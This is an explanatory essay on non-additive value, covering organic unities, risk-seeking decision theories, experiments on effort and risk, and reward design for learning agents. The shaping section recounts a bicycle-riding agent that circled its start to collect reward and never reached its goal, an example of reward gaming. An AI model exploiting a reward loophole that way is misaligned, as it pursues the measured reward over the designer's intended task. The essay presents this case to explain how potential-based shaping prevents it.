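Factors can combine in other ways. If they multiply, one factor can matter in most situations but make no difference where another is zero. Murderous intent might also make both drownings so bad that the method adds nothing, while the method still counts in euthanasia, where nobody has such an intent. These are only possibilities, and Kagan's objection doesn't settle whether killing is worse than letting die in euthanasia. A defender of Rachels could repair the argument with an independent reason to think that the method doesn't interact with the other things that differ between the cases, such as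 the motive, the illness and the patient's consent.

Brown traces the mistake to double counting. If the value of any two statements together were the sum of their separate values, a statement combined with itself would be worth twice as much as the statement alone. But combining a statement with itself changes nothing, so the value of every statement would have to be 0. Anyone who thinks that anything matters must therefore reject this form of additivity.

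Additivity no longer supports contrast arguments if it is corrected to count shared content only once. Brown illustrates this with Kant's view of happiness. A virtuous person is worth 6 if happy and 4 if unhappy, and a vicious person is worth 0 if happy and 2 if unhappy. Happiness adds 2 to the virtuous person's value and subtracts 2 from the vicious person's, which corrected additivity allows. Brown therefore suggests calling Kagan's target the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

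The correction relies on incomplete parts, such as "not a dangerous climb". Brown finds additivity implausible for parts that can exist on their own. For example, a painting may be good because its two halves contrast, although neither half contains any contrast.

### Where the extra value belongs

Philosophers who accept organic unities disagree about whether a part's value changes when it enters a whole. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, distinguishes two readings. On the holistic reading, which was Moore's, the parts keep their values and the whole has an additional value of its own. On the conditionality reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, the parts change value when they enter the whole, so no additional value is needed.

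In the compassion table, Jane's pain is still worth −3 on the holistic reading and the combination is worth 5, so the total is −10 − 3 + 5 = −8. On the conditionality reading, her pain is worth −3 when it has no object but +2 when it is compassion, so the total is −10 + 2 = −8. Hurka shows that the two readings can always agree on the overall value in this way.

Moore had to reject conditionality because he thought a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself. He argued that a part doesn't become valuable by being necessary for a valuable whole, any more than each stone in a pair becomes two. *Value Theory* (2014) uses a looser definition, on which intrinsic value can depend on a thing's relations to other things. It treats the choice of definition as having no substantive consequences, since any claim made with one can also be made with the other.

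The readings do suggest different attitudes. If Jane's pain becomes good, an onlooker has no reason to regret it. That seems wrong when the pain comes from compassion, because the onlooker can be glad that she cares and also sorry that she hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* makes the same argument about deserved punishment. If the pain became purely good, the right response would be only joy, but it seems better to feel both satisfaction that justice is being done and sorrow at the pain. The holistic reading explains this mixed response because the pain stays bad.

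Malicious pleasure is harder to account for on the holistic reading. Suppose John is pleased that Mary is in pain. On that reading, his pleasure keeps the value that pleasure has elsewhere, so his reaction contains something good even though the whole is bad. Many people see nothing good in it, and conditionality fits that judgement better. Hurka therefore lets the choice of reading depend on which evaluative view one wants to express.

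Others want one reading for every case. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues from a link between values and reasons that even intrinsic value can vary with context. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* also appeals to a link between values and reasons, but to defend Moore, and adds that letting values vary multiplies them needlessly.

Moore's reading can account for Jane's case: there is a reason to take her pain away, but a stronger reason not to. Taking it away gains 3, because it hurts, but loses the 5 that belongs to the combination, for a net loss of 2. The link can seem to support Dancy here because it implies that there should be a reason to take the pain away if it is still worth −3, and the net loss can make it look as if there is none.

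### Attempts to keep the sum

Zimmerman thinks the standard examples don't establish organic unities. He gives John's malicious pleasure a value of −10 for illustration. If the bare fact that John is pleased is worth +5, and no other part has any value, the combination must contribute −15. Mary's pain can't explain the −15, because John's pleasure would be malicious even if he were mistaken and Mary felt fine.

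Zimmerman solves this by denying that John's being pleased has a value of +5. The description "John is pleased" omits what he is pleased about, so Zimmerman thinks it picks out an "evaluatively inadequate" state, one that is neither good, bad nor neutral. In his view, only the fuller state, John's being pleased at Mary's pain, has a value, so there is no good part whose value could be inverted in the whole. He supports this by arguing that there is nothing to celebrate when someone enjoys another's pain.

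Zimmerman agrees that a pleasure about nothing in particular may be good, but John's pleasure doesn't contain one, because his is about Mary. The philosopher Noah Lemos objects that being pleased is better than being pained, even if we know nothing more about either. Zimmerman answers that we prefer being pleased for the sake of the fuller states that would make it true.

The proposal also needs a rule against double counting. If John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar, that state contains several less detailed ones worth −10 each. Zimmerman counts only basic values, roughly those of the least detailed states that have any value, so the cigar doesn't change the total.

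The same treatment doesn't work for compassion. Zimmerman once thought it did, but he now accepts that pain of a given length and intensity may be bad whatever it is about. He suggests that the good part balancing the pain is the fact that Jane is having an appropriate emotion. With the numbers above, that fact would be worth 5, and the total would be a plain sum of three parts, −10 − 3 + 5 = −8. The calculation is the same as Moore's, except that the 5 now belongs to a part. W. D. Ross had argued that the way elements occur together can't count as one more element. Zimmerman replies that this is less clear for states than for objects, though he admits he has no positive argument that compassion works as a sum.

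Describing an emotion as appropriate or inappropriate works better than some redescriptions, such as calling the danger of a climb "thrill". The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out four principles in Moore: it is good to love what is good and to hate what is evil, and it is evil to love what is evil and to hate what is good. With these principles, one can judge whether an emotion is appropriate without first knowing what the whole situation is worth. They also apply to new cases, such as envy.

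But the rule works like multiplication. If love and good each count as 1, and hate and evil each count as −1, the product is 1 for an appropriate emotion and −1 for an inappropriate one. The total adds a value for pain to a value for appropriateness, but Jane's pain still doesn't change that total by a constant amount. With a fixed penalty on pain and no separate reward for appropriateness, Jane would score higher if she felt nothing.

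*Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* defends Chisholm's side against several recent objections. One is that organic unities lead to "evaluative schizophrenia", the divided attitude of favouring a part while condemning the whole. A divided attitude seems right for compassion and deserved punishment, so the objection is stronger for malicious pleasure.

Zimmerman doubts that much depends on the dispute, because both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes. That is fair when choosing between complete outcomes whose values are already known. But someone who has to work out those values from the parts needs to know whether a part's effect carries over to new combinations, and the relabelling doesn't remove that problem.

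Summation is most convincing when the part left out of the sum is an ordinary effect. *Organic Unities* mentions the view that a life of varied days is better than a life that repeats one equally good day. Critics reply that repetition causes boredom. If boredom explains the difference, the repeated days weren't equally good, and adding up the value of each day works once boredom is included.

### Experiments on pain and effort

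People who seek out pain or hard work may likewise value the unpleasant element as part of an experience, or they may value something it produces.

Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Glad to Be Sad, and Other Examples of Benign Masochism*, asked American students and online workers about 29 activities that are unpleasant at first, including ones that involve sadness, fear, exhaustion, disgust and the burn of hot food. Substantial numbers in both samples enjoyed them. Rozin and colleagues suggest that the body reacts as if to a threat while the person knows there is no danger, and that people take pleasure in this mastery of mind over body.

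If so, the burn of a chilli produces a pleasure that outweighs it, and a sum with separate terms for burn and mastery could be correct. The ratings don't settle this, because people rated the activity as a whole and nobody experienced the mastery without the burn. They do show that a penalty based only on the initial unpleasantness would steer many people away from things they enjoy.

Effort is also unpleasant in general. A 2024 meta-analysis of 170 studies with 4,670 participants (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*) found a strong association between mental effort and negative feelings. Yet people sometimes value things more highly when they made them themselves, which Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named the IKEA effect. In one experiment with 52 participants, those who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of $0.78 to keep it, while those given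 a pre-assembled one bid $0.48. In another, with 106 participants, people bid $0.23 for origami they had folded themselves, but others bid $0.05 for the same pieces and $0.27 for pieces by experts.

The bids were for objects, so they show that labour can raise the value of its product, not that people value the labour itself. In an experiment with 39 participants, people who finished their boxes bid $1.46, while those who had to stop early bid $0.59. Part of that gap may reflect the inconvenience of an unfinished box. But labour's effect on value also disappeared when participants built something and then took it apart, which suggests that labour adds value only when it leaves a finished product.

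More recent work casts doubt on effort as the cause. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and How Does Labour Lead to Love?*, found the IKEA effect in children from about age five. Among five- and six-year-olds, the time spent on an object didn't change the size of the effect, and ownership alone couldn't explain it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children come to see their creations as connected with themselves. If so, children value an object because they made it, and effort matters only because it is usually needed to make something.

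Clay and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor*, came closer to testing effort itself. They first rewarded some participants according to the effort they put into a memory task. All participants then chose the difficulty of their arithmetic problems, knowing that performance no longer earned anything. Those whose reward had depended on effort chose harder problems. The laboratory experiment had 121 participants, and five online experiments with 1,457 participants in total supported the finding.

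Because there was no payment left to earn, this is better evidence that people can value effort itself, although a habit formed during training, or satisfaction at solving a hard problem, could produce similar choices. If training makes effort more attractive in general, a separable reward can represent that by changing the weight on effort, so the result isn't evidence of non-separable value. To show an interaction, an experimenter would have to find that the same person values effort in one context and dislikes it in another, with the results of the effort held constant.

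Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) review the evidence in *The Effort Paradox* and conclude that effort counts against an option but can also add to its value, and that people sometimes choose an option precisely because it is hard. Mountaineers do this when they climb a peak they could reach by cable car. It is difficult to hold the results constant in this example, because both routes lead to the same view but only climbing brings the achievement of having climbed the mountain. In Moore's terms, the climbing is part of that achievement, whereas broken eggs are only a means to an omelette.

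## Why removing risk lowers value for a risk-seeking agent

Risk is the usual example of an element that is bad on its own but some agents want. There are at least five explanations of why an agent might prefer a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain, and they differ over which part of the gamble's value isn't a sum.

### Risk, variance and danger

A coin flip that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an average payoff of 5. Removing the risk means replacing the coin flip with a sure 5. This lowers the value for a risk-seeking agent, which by definition prefers the coin flip to the sure 5.

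Variance measures how spread out the payoffs are, as the average squared distance from the mean. A coin flip that pays 10 for heads and 0 for tails has a variance of 25, because both payoffs are 5 away from the mean. Danger is a chance of harm. A coin flip between 100 and 110 has the same variance but no danger. Removing danger also tends to raise the average payoff. If someone insures the first coin flip so that tails pays 5, the average rises from 5 to 7.5, and most risk-seekers would be pleased. Less commonly, the chance of harm is part of the attraction, as it is for a mountaineer who prefers a dangerous climb to the same climb made safe.

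All five accounts below put the coin flip above the sure 5. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| What the agent values | Coin flip | Sure 5 | Where the sum fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square of the payoff | 50 | 25 | Between increments of payoff |
| Reaching a payoff of 8 | 0.5 | 0 | Between increments of payoff |
| The mean plus a tenth of the variance | 7.5 | 5 | Between heads and tails |
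| Payoffs, with extra weight on the better ones | 7.07 | 5 | Between heads and tails |
| Payoffs, plus 1 for gambling | 6 | 5 | Between risk and certainty |

### Utilities that curve or jump

Expected utility theory values a gamble at the average utility of its payoffs. This average is a sum with one term for each state of nature, which here means each way the coin can land. If utility is the square of the payoff, heads contributes half of 100 and tails contributes nothing, so the coin flip is worth 50. Removing the risk raises the tails payoff from 0 to 5, which adds 12.5, and lowers the heads payoff from 10 to 5, which subtracts 37.5. Each effect is the same whatever the other side of the coin pays.

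Utility is not additive within each state. The first 5 units of payoff add 25 to utility and the next 5 add 75, so the interaction between them is 100 − 25 − 25 + 0 = 50. The coin flip gives the agent both increments or neither, while the sure 5 always gives one. As with the gambles on cars and money, the difference in value is half the interaction, so the coin flip is worth 25 more than the sure 5. Any convex utility, one that rises increasingly steeply, makes a gamble worth at least as much as receiving its mean payoff for certain. Lara Buchak cites Jensen's 1906 inequality for this in *Risk and Tradeoffs*.

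With squared payoffs, risk happens to have a constant effect. The average of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance (25 + 25 here), so each unit of variance adds 1 to that average, whatever the mean. A penalty on variance would therefore always have the wrong sign.

A threshold is different. Suppose the agent needs a payoff of 8 and cares about nothing else. The coin flip succeeds half the time and the sure 5 never does. Now add 4 to every payoff, so that the coin flip pays 4 or 14 and its mean is 9:

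| Mean payoff | Value with risk | Value without risk | Effect of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The sign reverses between the two rows, so neither a fixed penalty nor a fixed bonus on variance can be right in both. In one of Buchak's examples, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so she prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. If the ticket cost $60, she would take the coin flip, because $50 would no longer be enough.

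### A bonus for variance

A common way to discourage risk is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. If the multiple is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus. With a bonus of 0.1 per unit of variance, a coin flip with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25 is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5.

This formula is separable in the mean and the variance, but it isn't a sum over states, because the variance depends on how far apart heads and tails are. Suppose someone offers to raise the tails payoff from 0 to 5:

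| Heads pays | Value if tails pays 0 | Value if tails pays 5 | Effect of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 8.125 | +0.625 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.125 | −1.875 |

The agent in the second row would turn down free money, and would even pay to make its bad outcome worse, because that increases the spread. Rewarding variance directly to make an agent bold can therefore make it self-destructive. The agent violates stochastic dominance, the requirement that shifting probability to better outcomes never makes a gamble worse. Expected utility satisfies this requirement as long as utility rises with the payoff.

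### Weights that depend on rank

Expected utility theory has to explain every attitude to risk by the shape of the utility function. Buchak thinks this misdescribes some people. In her example, Bob gets as much pleasure from a second $50 as from the first, but he still prefers $50 for certain to a coin flip between $0 and $100. His reason concerns the gamble as a whole, not the value of particular sums. A risk-seeker can also value every dollar equally but think that a chance of the big prize is worth giving up a guarantee.

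Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the shape of the utility function explains small-stakes choices poorly. If a person with concave utility turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down one between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount. Similarly, a person with convex utility who accepts a coin flip between losing $110 and gaining $100 at every level of wealth must also accept one between losing any amount and gaining $1,000, which few people who enjoy small bets would do.

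Another approach replaces probabilities with decision weights, but the weights can't depend on probability alone. If an outcome with probability p gets the weight √p, a coin flip between 10 and 9.9 is worth 0.707 × 19.9 = 14.1, more than a sure 10. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) proves that weights that depend only on probability add up to 1 for every gamble only if they equal the probabilities.

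In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that he found the solution while trying to correct a 1977 model with this flaw. He let an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. In his example, a person earns between $20,000 and $21,000 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a job that pays $1 million a year. Each exact income in the ordinary range also has a 1 in 100,000 chance, but it seems reasonable to give the extreme outcome a different weight.

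For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak writes the value as

u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = √p and utility equals the payoff, the coin flip is worth 0.707 × 10 = 7.07. If r(p) = p², it is worth only 2.5. With more outcomes, one starts from the worst and adds each step up, multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that far. For equal chances of 0, 5 and 10, the square-root agent gets 5 × √(2/3) + 5 × √(1/3) = 6.97.

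Quiggin's 1982 version of the theory set r(½) = ½, so it valued every coin flip as expected utility does. The later, general form dropped this requirement, which allows r to be a square root. Diecidue and Wakker describe a concave r, such as the square root, as optimism, because it gives more weight to good outcomes than to equally likely bad ones. In many experiments, people overweight both the best and the worst outcomes, which could explain why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance.

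Rank-dependent value isn't a sum of separate terms for each state, because a payoff's weight depends on its rank. When heads pays 10, raising the tails payoff from 0 to 5 adds 0.293 × 5 = 1.46. When heads pays nothing, tails becomes the better state and the same increase adds 0.707 × 5 = 3.54. The interaction is −2.07. Despite this negative interaction, raising a single payoff always increases the value, because every weight is positive.

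An extreme optimist considers only the best outcome. This agent is indifferent between the original coin flip and one that pays 5 on tails, although the second is better. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) avoids this by letting r cover an infinite range. The best outcome can then get infinite weight while every other outcome still gets positive weight, so the rule satisfies stochastic dominance.

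### The sure-thing principle

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known axiomatic basis for expected utility, includes the sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between gambles not depend on any state in which they have the same result. The principle requires preferences to be separable over states, so rank-dependent agents can violate it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses 100 lottery tickets to illustrate a famous violation of separability, due to Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to an option that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Both options pay $2,400 on the same 66 tickets. If that shared payment is changed to nothing, many people instead prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34.

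The square-root agent violates the principle too. Suppose an urn contains one red, one white and one blue ball, and the agent chooses between a gamble on red against white and a sure 6 if either comes up. The blue ball pays the same either way:

| Option | Red | White | Blue | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.77 |
| Sure 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8.16 |
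| Sure 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8.31 |

If blue pays nothing, the gamble raises the chance of winning 10 from 0 to 1/3. If blue pays 10, it raises that chance from 1/3 to 2/3. An optimist gives more weight to the first increase, so swapping the gamble for the sure 6 lowers the value when blue pays nothing and raises it when blue pays 10.

The argument for the principle is that the choice makes no difference if the blue ball comes up, so the agent should decide by what happens otherwise. Agents who reject this reasoning can do worse when they face a sequence of choices. The philosopher Rachael Briggs raised this problem for a cautious agent, and it also arises for the optimist here. Suppose the blue ball pays 10, so the optimist plans to take the sure 6. Someone offers to reveal whether the ball is blue before the choice, and to add 0.1 to every payoff if the agent listens. If the ball isn't blue,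 red and white become equally likely and the gamble is worth 7.07, more than the sure 6, so the agent will abandon the plan. The agent foresees this, so it values listening at 8.16 + 0.1 = 8.26 and refusing at 8.31. It therefore turns down both the information and the money, although listening and then sticking to the plan would be worth 8.41.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that this depends on how one thinks of an agent. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan and keeps to it, so it listens and gets 8.41. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. On the view behind sophisticated choice, an agent is a series of momentary selves who can't bind one another, so the plan worth 8.41 isn't available to any of them. Similarly, two people can reach an outcome they both dislike without either making a mistake. Buchak concedes that her theory can't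 be combined with both sophisticated choice and the claim that the standards of rationality apply to the agent over time.

Her reply works best for agents that can commit to a plan. Reinforcement learning often fixes a policy before the agent acts, which resembles resolute choice. An agent that makes a new plan at every step can't rely on her reply.

Briggs also objects that giving up the principle makes decisions harder, since an agent can't evaluate parts of a gamble separately. Buchak shows that this is only partly true. In Briggs's example, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a topping. It is worth between −50 and −30 if cursed and between 10 and 30 if not. A rank-dependent agent can evaluate the cursed and uncursed cases separately because every uncursed outcome ranks above every cursed one. It can't do this for the cases with and without a topping, since each includes both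 good and bad outcomes.

Richard Pettigrew tried to restore the ordinary probability-weighted sum by redescribing each outcome to include the gamble that produced it. In the original coin flip, the 10 has a weight of 0.707 and a probability of 0.5, so "10 won on this coin flip" gets a utility of 0.707 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 14.1. The expected utility is then half of 14.1, or 7.07, which matches the risk-weighted value. Buchak objects that the new utilities don't correspond to any recognisable preference. Subtracting 20 from all the original utilities changes no choices, but it gives the win a new utility of −14.1 and the loss −11.7, so the loss now appears better.

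Pettigrew also argues that expected utilities are better estimates. Suppose one bet pays 10 on heads and another pays 10 on tails. The optimist values each at 7.07. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors total 8.6 + 50 = 58.6, compared with 50 if each estimate is 5. Buchak answers that an agent uses a gamble's value to rank it as a means to the agent's ends, not to predict what it will pay. This seems right for choosing between gambles, but it means nobody should read a risk-seeking agent's values as forecasts.

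The theory may not explain the choices that motivated it. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that it applies only when the description of each outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and that it then does not easily produce the usual Allais preferences. A prize of $2,400 is itself a gamble on how the rest of life goes, which makes the distinction between certainty and risk less clear. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, offered two defences against an earlier version of this objection, and Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both.

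### A value for gambling itself

Unlike these accounts, Fishburn's *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* treats risk as something the agent enjoys. It adds a separate term to a gamble's expected utility when the agent compares the gamble with a sure thing. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) uses one function, v, for sure outcomes and another, u, for the outcomes of gambles. If v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, the sure 5 is worth 5, and the coin flip between 0 and 10 is worth the average of 1 and 11, which is 6.

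Suppose a risk-seeking agent values a gamble at its expected payoff, plus a bonus of 1 whenever the payoffs differ between states. The bonus isn't separable, because it depends on comparing the states and so can't be written as a sum over them. If a fair coin pays 10 on heads and 9.9 on tails, the gamble is worth 9.95 + 1 = 10.95. Raising the tails payoff to 10 lowers the value to 10, because it removes the risk and therefore the bonus.

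Diecidue and colleagues prove that this kind of violation is unavoidable in their model, which satisfies stochastic dominance only if the utility of gambling disappears. Their example is a roulette player who bets the same stake on odd and on even. The player breaks even unless the ball lands on zero, which has a 1 in 37 chance and means losing both stakes. With a stake of 1 on each, the value is 1 − 2/37 ≈ 0.95, so the player prefers these bets to not playing, which is worth 0.

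One could defend the player by counting excitement as part of the outcome, since staying away from the table brings none. This is sound if someone can measure excitement without looking at which bet the player chose. Without that restriction, the value of gambling could depend freely on both the gamble and the alternative, and Diecidue and colleagues show that the theory would then fit any set of preferences, including circular ones.

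This account comes closest to describing the mountaineer, but it still has to include an interaction between danger and climbing. A constant bonus for danger would make danger attractive even without a climb, and the mountaineer dislikes danger on its own.

### What animals and people do

Researchers have tested how thresholds affect risk-taking in foraging animals. A small bird that needs 8 units of food to survive the night should prefer an even chance of 0 or 10 to a sure 5, but should avoid risk if the sure amount is enough. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. Caraco, Martindale and Whittam (1980) offered yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, a choice between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds preferred the constant option when they could expect to meet their energy needs and the variable one when they couldn't. In a later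 experiment by Caraco and colleagues (1990), juncos avoided risk at 19°C and sought it at 1°C, when keeping warm takes more energy.

Later evidence for the energy-budget rule is weaker. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996), a review, found that animals mostly avoid variability in the amount of food or are indifferent to it, but usually prefer variability in the delay before food arrives. The preference for variable delays doesn't require a threshold. If the value of food is 1 divided by the delay in seconds, the curve is convex, so an even chance of waiting 1 or 9 seconds is worth more (0.56) than a sure wait of 5 seconds (0.2). Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) concluded that the rule had little solid support as a general account of animal behaviour.

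One of the clearer results in its favour comes from pea plants. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, one constant and one variable. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low and in the constant pot when it was high.

Some experiments find that a gamble can motivate people more than its best outcome would. In *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015) asked participants to drink a large amount of water in two minutes. When the reward was a sure $2, 43% finished, compared with 70% when it was equally likely to be $1 or $2. A utility of gambling can explain this, but convex utility and rank-dependent weights cannot, because both put a gamble's value between those of its worst and best outcomes. However, the effect appeared only when people focused on pursuing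 the reward and not on the reward itself, which suggests that uncertainty made the task more exciting rather than the prize more valuable.

Gneezy, List and Wu (2006) found the opposite of risk seeking in *The Uncertainty Effect*. Participants would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 gift certificate, but only $16.12 for a lottery ticket that would give them a certificate worth either $50 or $100. They valued the gamble below its worst outcome, as if gambling had a large negative utility.

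Keren and Willemsen (2009) found that the effect disappeared among participants who understood the instructions, but Simonsohn (2009) replicated it and argued that misunderstanding couldn't explain it. *When Risk Is Weird* (Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2018) argues instead that people pay less when a transaction has an odd, unexplained feature, such as having to buy a coin flip to get a gift certificate. Adding such a feature without risk lowered what people would pay as much as adding risk did, and adding risk to an already odd transaction didn't lower it further. The original result is therefore weak evidence that people dislike uncertainty itself.

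Research on dangerous sports also gives reason for caution about what people are seeking. *Great Expectations* (Barlow, Woodman and Hardy, 2013) presents a questionnaire that distinguishes between seeking sensation, regulating emotion and wanting a sense of control over one's life. Skydivers' motives were strongly associated with seeking sensation, while mountaineers' were associated with emotion and control but not with sensation. Celsi, Rose and Leigh (1993) found that skydivers' motives also change with experience, from thrill towards mastery and belonging to a group.

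If mountaineers want to stay in control when it matters, danger may be valuable because it makes control matter. Removing the danger would then lower the value of the climb, but an equally demanding challenge without danger might be a substitute for the climb. Questionnaires can't settle this, because they don't offer climbers the same challenge without the danger.

### Risk-seeking objectives in machine learning

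One standard way to make a learning agent sensitive to risk is exponential utility, which replaces the average return with

(1/β) × log of the average of exp(β × return).

The agent seeks risk when β is positive and avoids it when β is negative. The coin flip between 0 and 10 is worth 6.20 to the agent with β = 0.1 and 3.80 with β = −0.1. As β grows, the value approaches the best outcome, 10. Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, provably can't express these attitudes to risk in general.

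The usual discounting of later rewards can reverse this agent's preferences. At β = 0.1, the agent values the coin flip between 0 and 10 at 6.20, so it prefers the flip to a sure 6. If both arrive late enough for the discount factor to halve them, the flip is between 0 and 5 and is worth 2.81, so the agent prefers the sure 3. This happens because discounting shrinks the stakes, and exponential utility is closer to risk-neutral when the stakes are small. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) develops versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, for exponential utility with discounting. Research on exponential utility in sequential decisions goes back at least to Howard and Matheson in 1972, but according to the 2026 paper, these are the first algorithms of their kind.

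Language model training has recently adopted another risk-seeking objective, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. A model often makes several attempts, and a checker such as a set of software tests picks out a correct one. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) writes pass@k as the expected maximum of k rewards, a form that also covers partial credit.

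Suppose a risky method has an even chance of earning full credit or none, and a safe method always earns half credit. With one attempt, both score 0.5 on average. If the best of two independent attempts counts, the risky method fails only when both attempts fail, so it averages 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the safe method still scores 0.5. With eight attempts, the risky method averages 0.996.

Training on the best of k attempts is another form of rank-dependent value. If a single attempt has probability p of reaching some level, the best of k attempts reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training on the best of k therefore values a single attempt by Buchak's formula, with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. This function is concave, like the square root, and for k = 2 it gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.75. The objective becomes ordinary expected utility again if one treats the whole set of attempts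 as the outcome. Scoring a slate only by its best item has the same structure.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding single attempts makes models prefer conservative actions and settle on a mediocre strategy. They used pass@k as the training reward instead and found that the model explored more. On a set of puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way kept improving later in training and outperformed the same model trained in the standard way.

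This may be because training on pass@k gives the most weight to hard problems and very little to those the model usually solves. A small increase in p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. With four attempts, this factor is 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time.

Earlier methods mostly trained a model to imitate the best of several answers from a fixed model. *RSPO* (2025), short for risk-seeking policy optimisation, instead trains the model directly to maximise pass@k, or max@k when rewards vary by degree. Walder and Karkhanis had extended the objective to such rewards in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). Policy-gradient methods adjust a model according to each answer's advantage, roughly how much better it did than expected. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*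 (2026) proposes an estimate of the advantage that averages zero, which makes training more stable.

Best-of-k training suits a model only if someone will use the best of its k attempts. Suppose model A always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while model B solves each 40% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A averages 50% and B 40%. With two attempts, A still averages 50% but B reaches 64%. A programmer with good tests should prefer B, but someone who asks once and can't check the answer should prefer A.

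## Penalty terms and reward shaping, and what they assume

A penalty with a fixed weight λ on a cost c turns the task reward r into

r′ = r − λc.

The weight λ is an exchange rate between task reward and cost, and it is the same in every state. With λ = 2, the agent accepts one more unit of cost whenever that brings more than 2 units of task reward. Designers mostly find λ by trial and error. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 in each test environment and kept the one whose agent scored best on a measure of what the designer wanted, which was hidden from the agent.

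A search like this can find the best exchange rate, but it can't help if the right rate differs between contexts.

### Why no weight on danger works

No single weight on danger reproduces the mountaineer's values (3 for a safe climb, 8 for a dangerous one, −4 for danger alone and 0 for neither), and none gives even the right ranking. Suppose a designer rewards climbing with some amount a and penalises danger with weight λ. The dangerous climb is then worth a − λ, the safe climb a, danger alone −λ, and neither 0. Two comparisons in the mountaineer's ranking conflict:

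- Danger alone must be worse than neither, so −λ < 0 and λ must be positive.
- The dangerous climb must beat the safe one, so a − λ > a and λ must be negative.

Changing the reward for climbing doesn't help, because a cancels out of the second comparison.

With λ = −5, which is a bonus for danger, the agent correctly chooses the dangerous climb. But when a storm closes the mountain, it looks for danger elsewhere, because danger earns a reward of 5 even without the climb. A fixed weight is good enough only if the agent always climbs or never does.

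One extra feature repairs the reward. Let x be 1 if the agent climbs and y be 1 if there is danger, and let both be 0 otherwise. Then

r = 3x − 4y + 9xy

gives all four values correctly. The 9 is the interaction, and the weight on danger, 9x − 4, now depends on whether the agent climbs. If only the ranking matters, any weight above 4 on the product will do. The new reward is as easy to train on as the old one, but the designer has to know that the interaction exists, and the agent's sensors have to detect both elements.

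### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers also add terms to a reward to speed up learning, but these terms can encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified version in which every step costs 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward and a step back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

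Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to prevent this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step forward. A step back then loses the 3 that the step forward gained. The pair earns −2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

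The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states. For the first three steps, the added terms, discounted to the start, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

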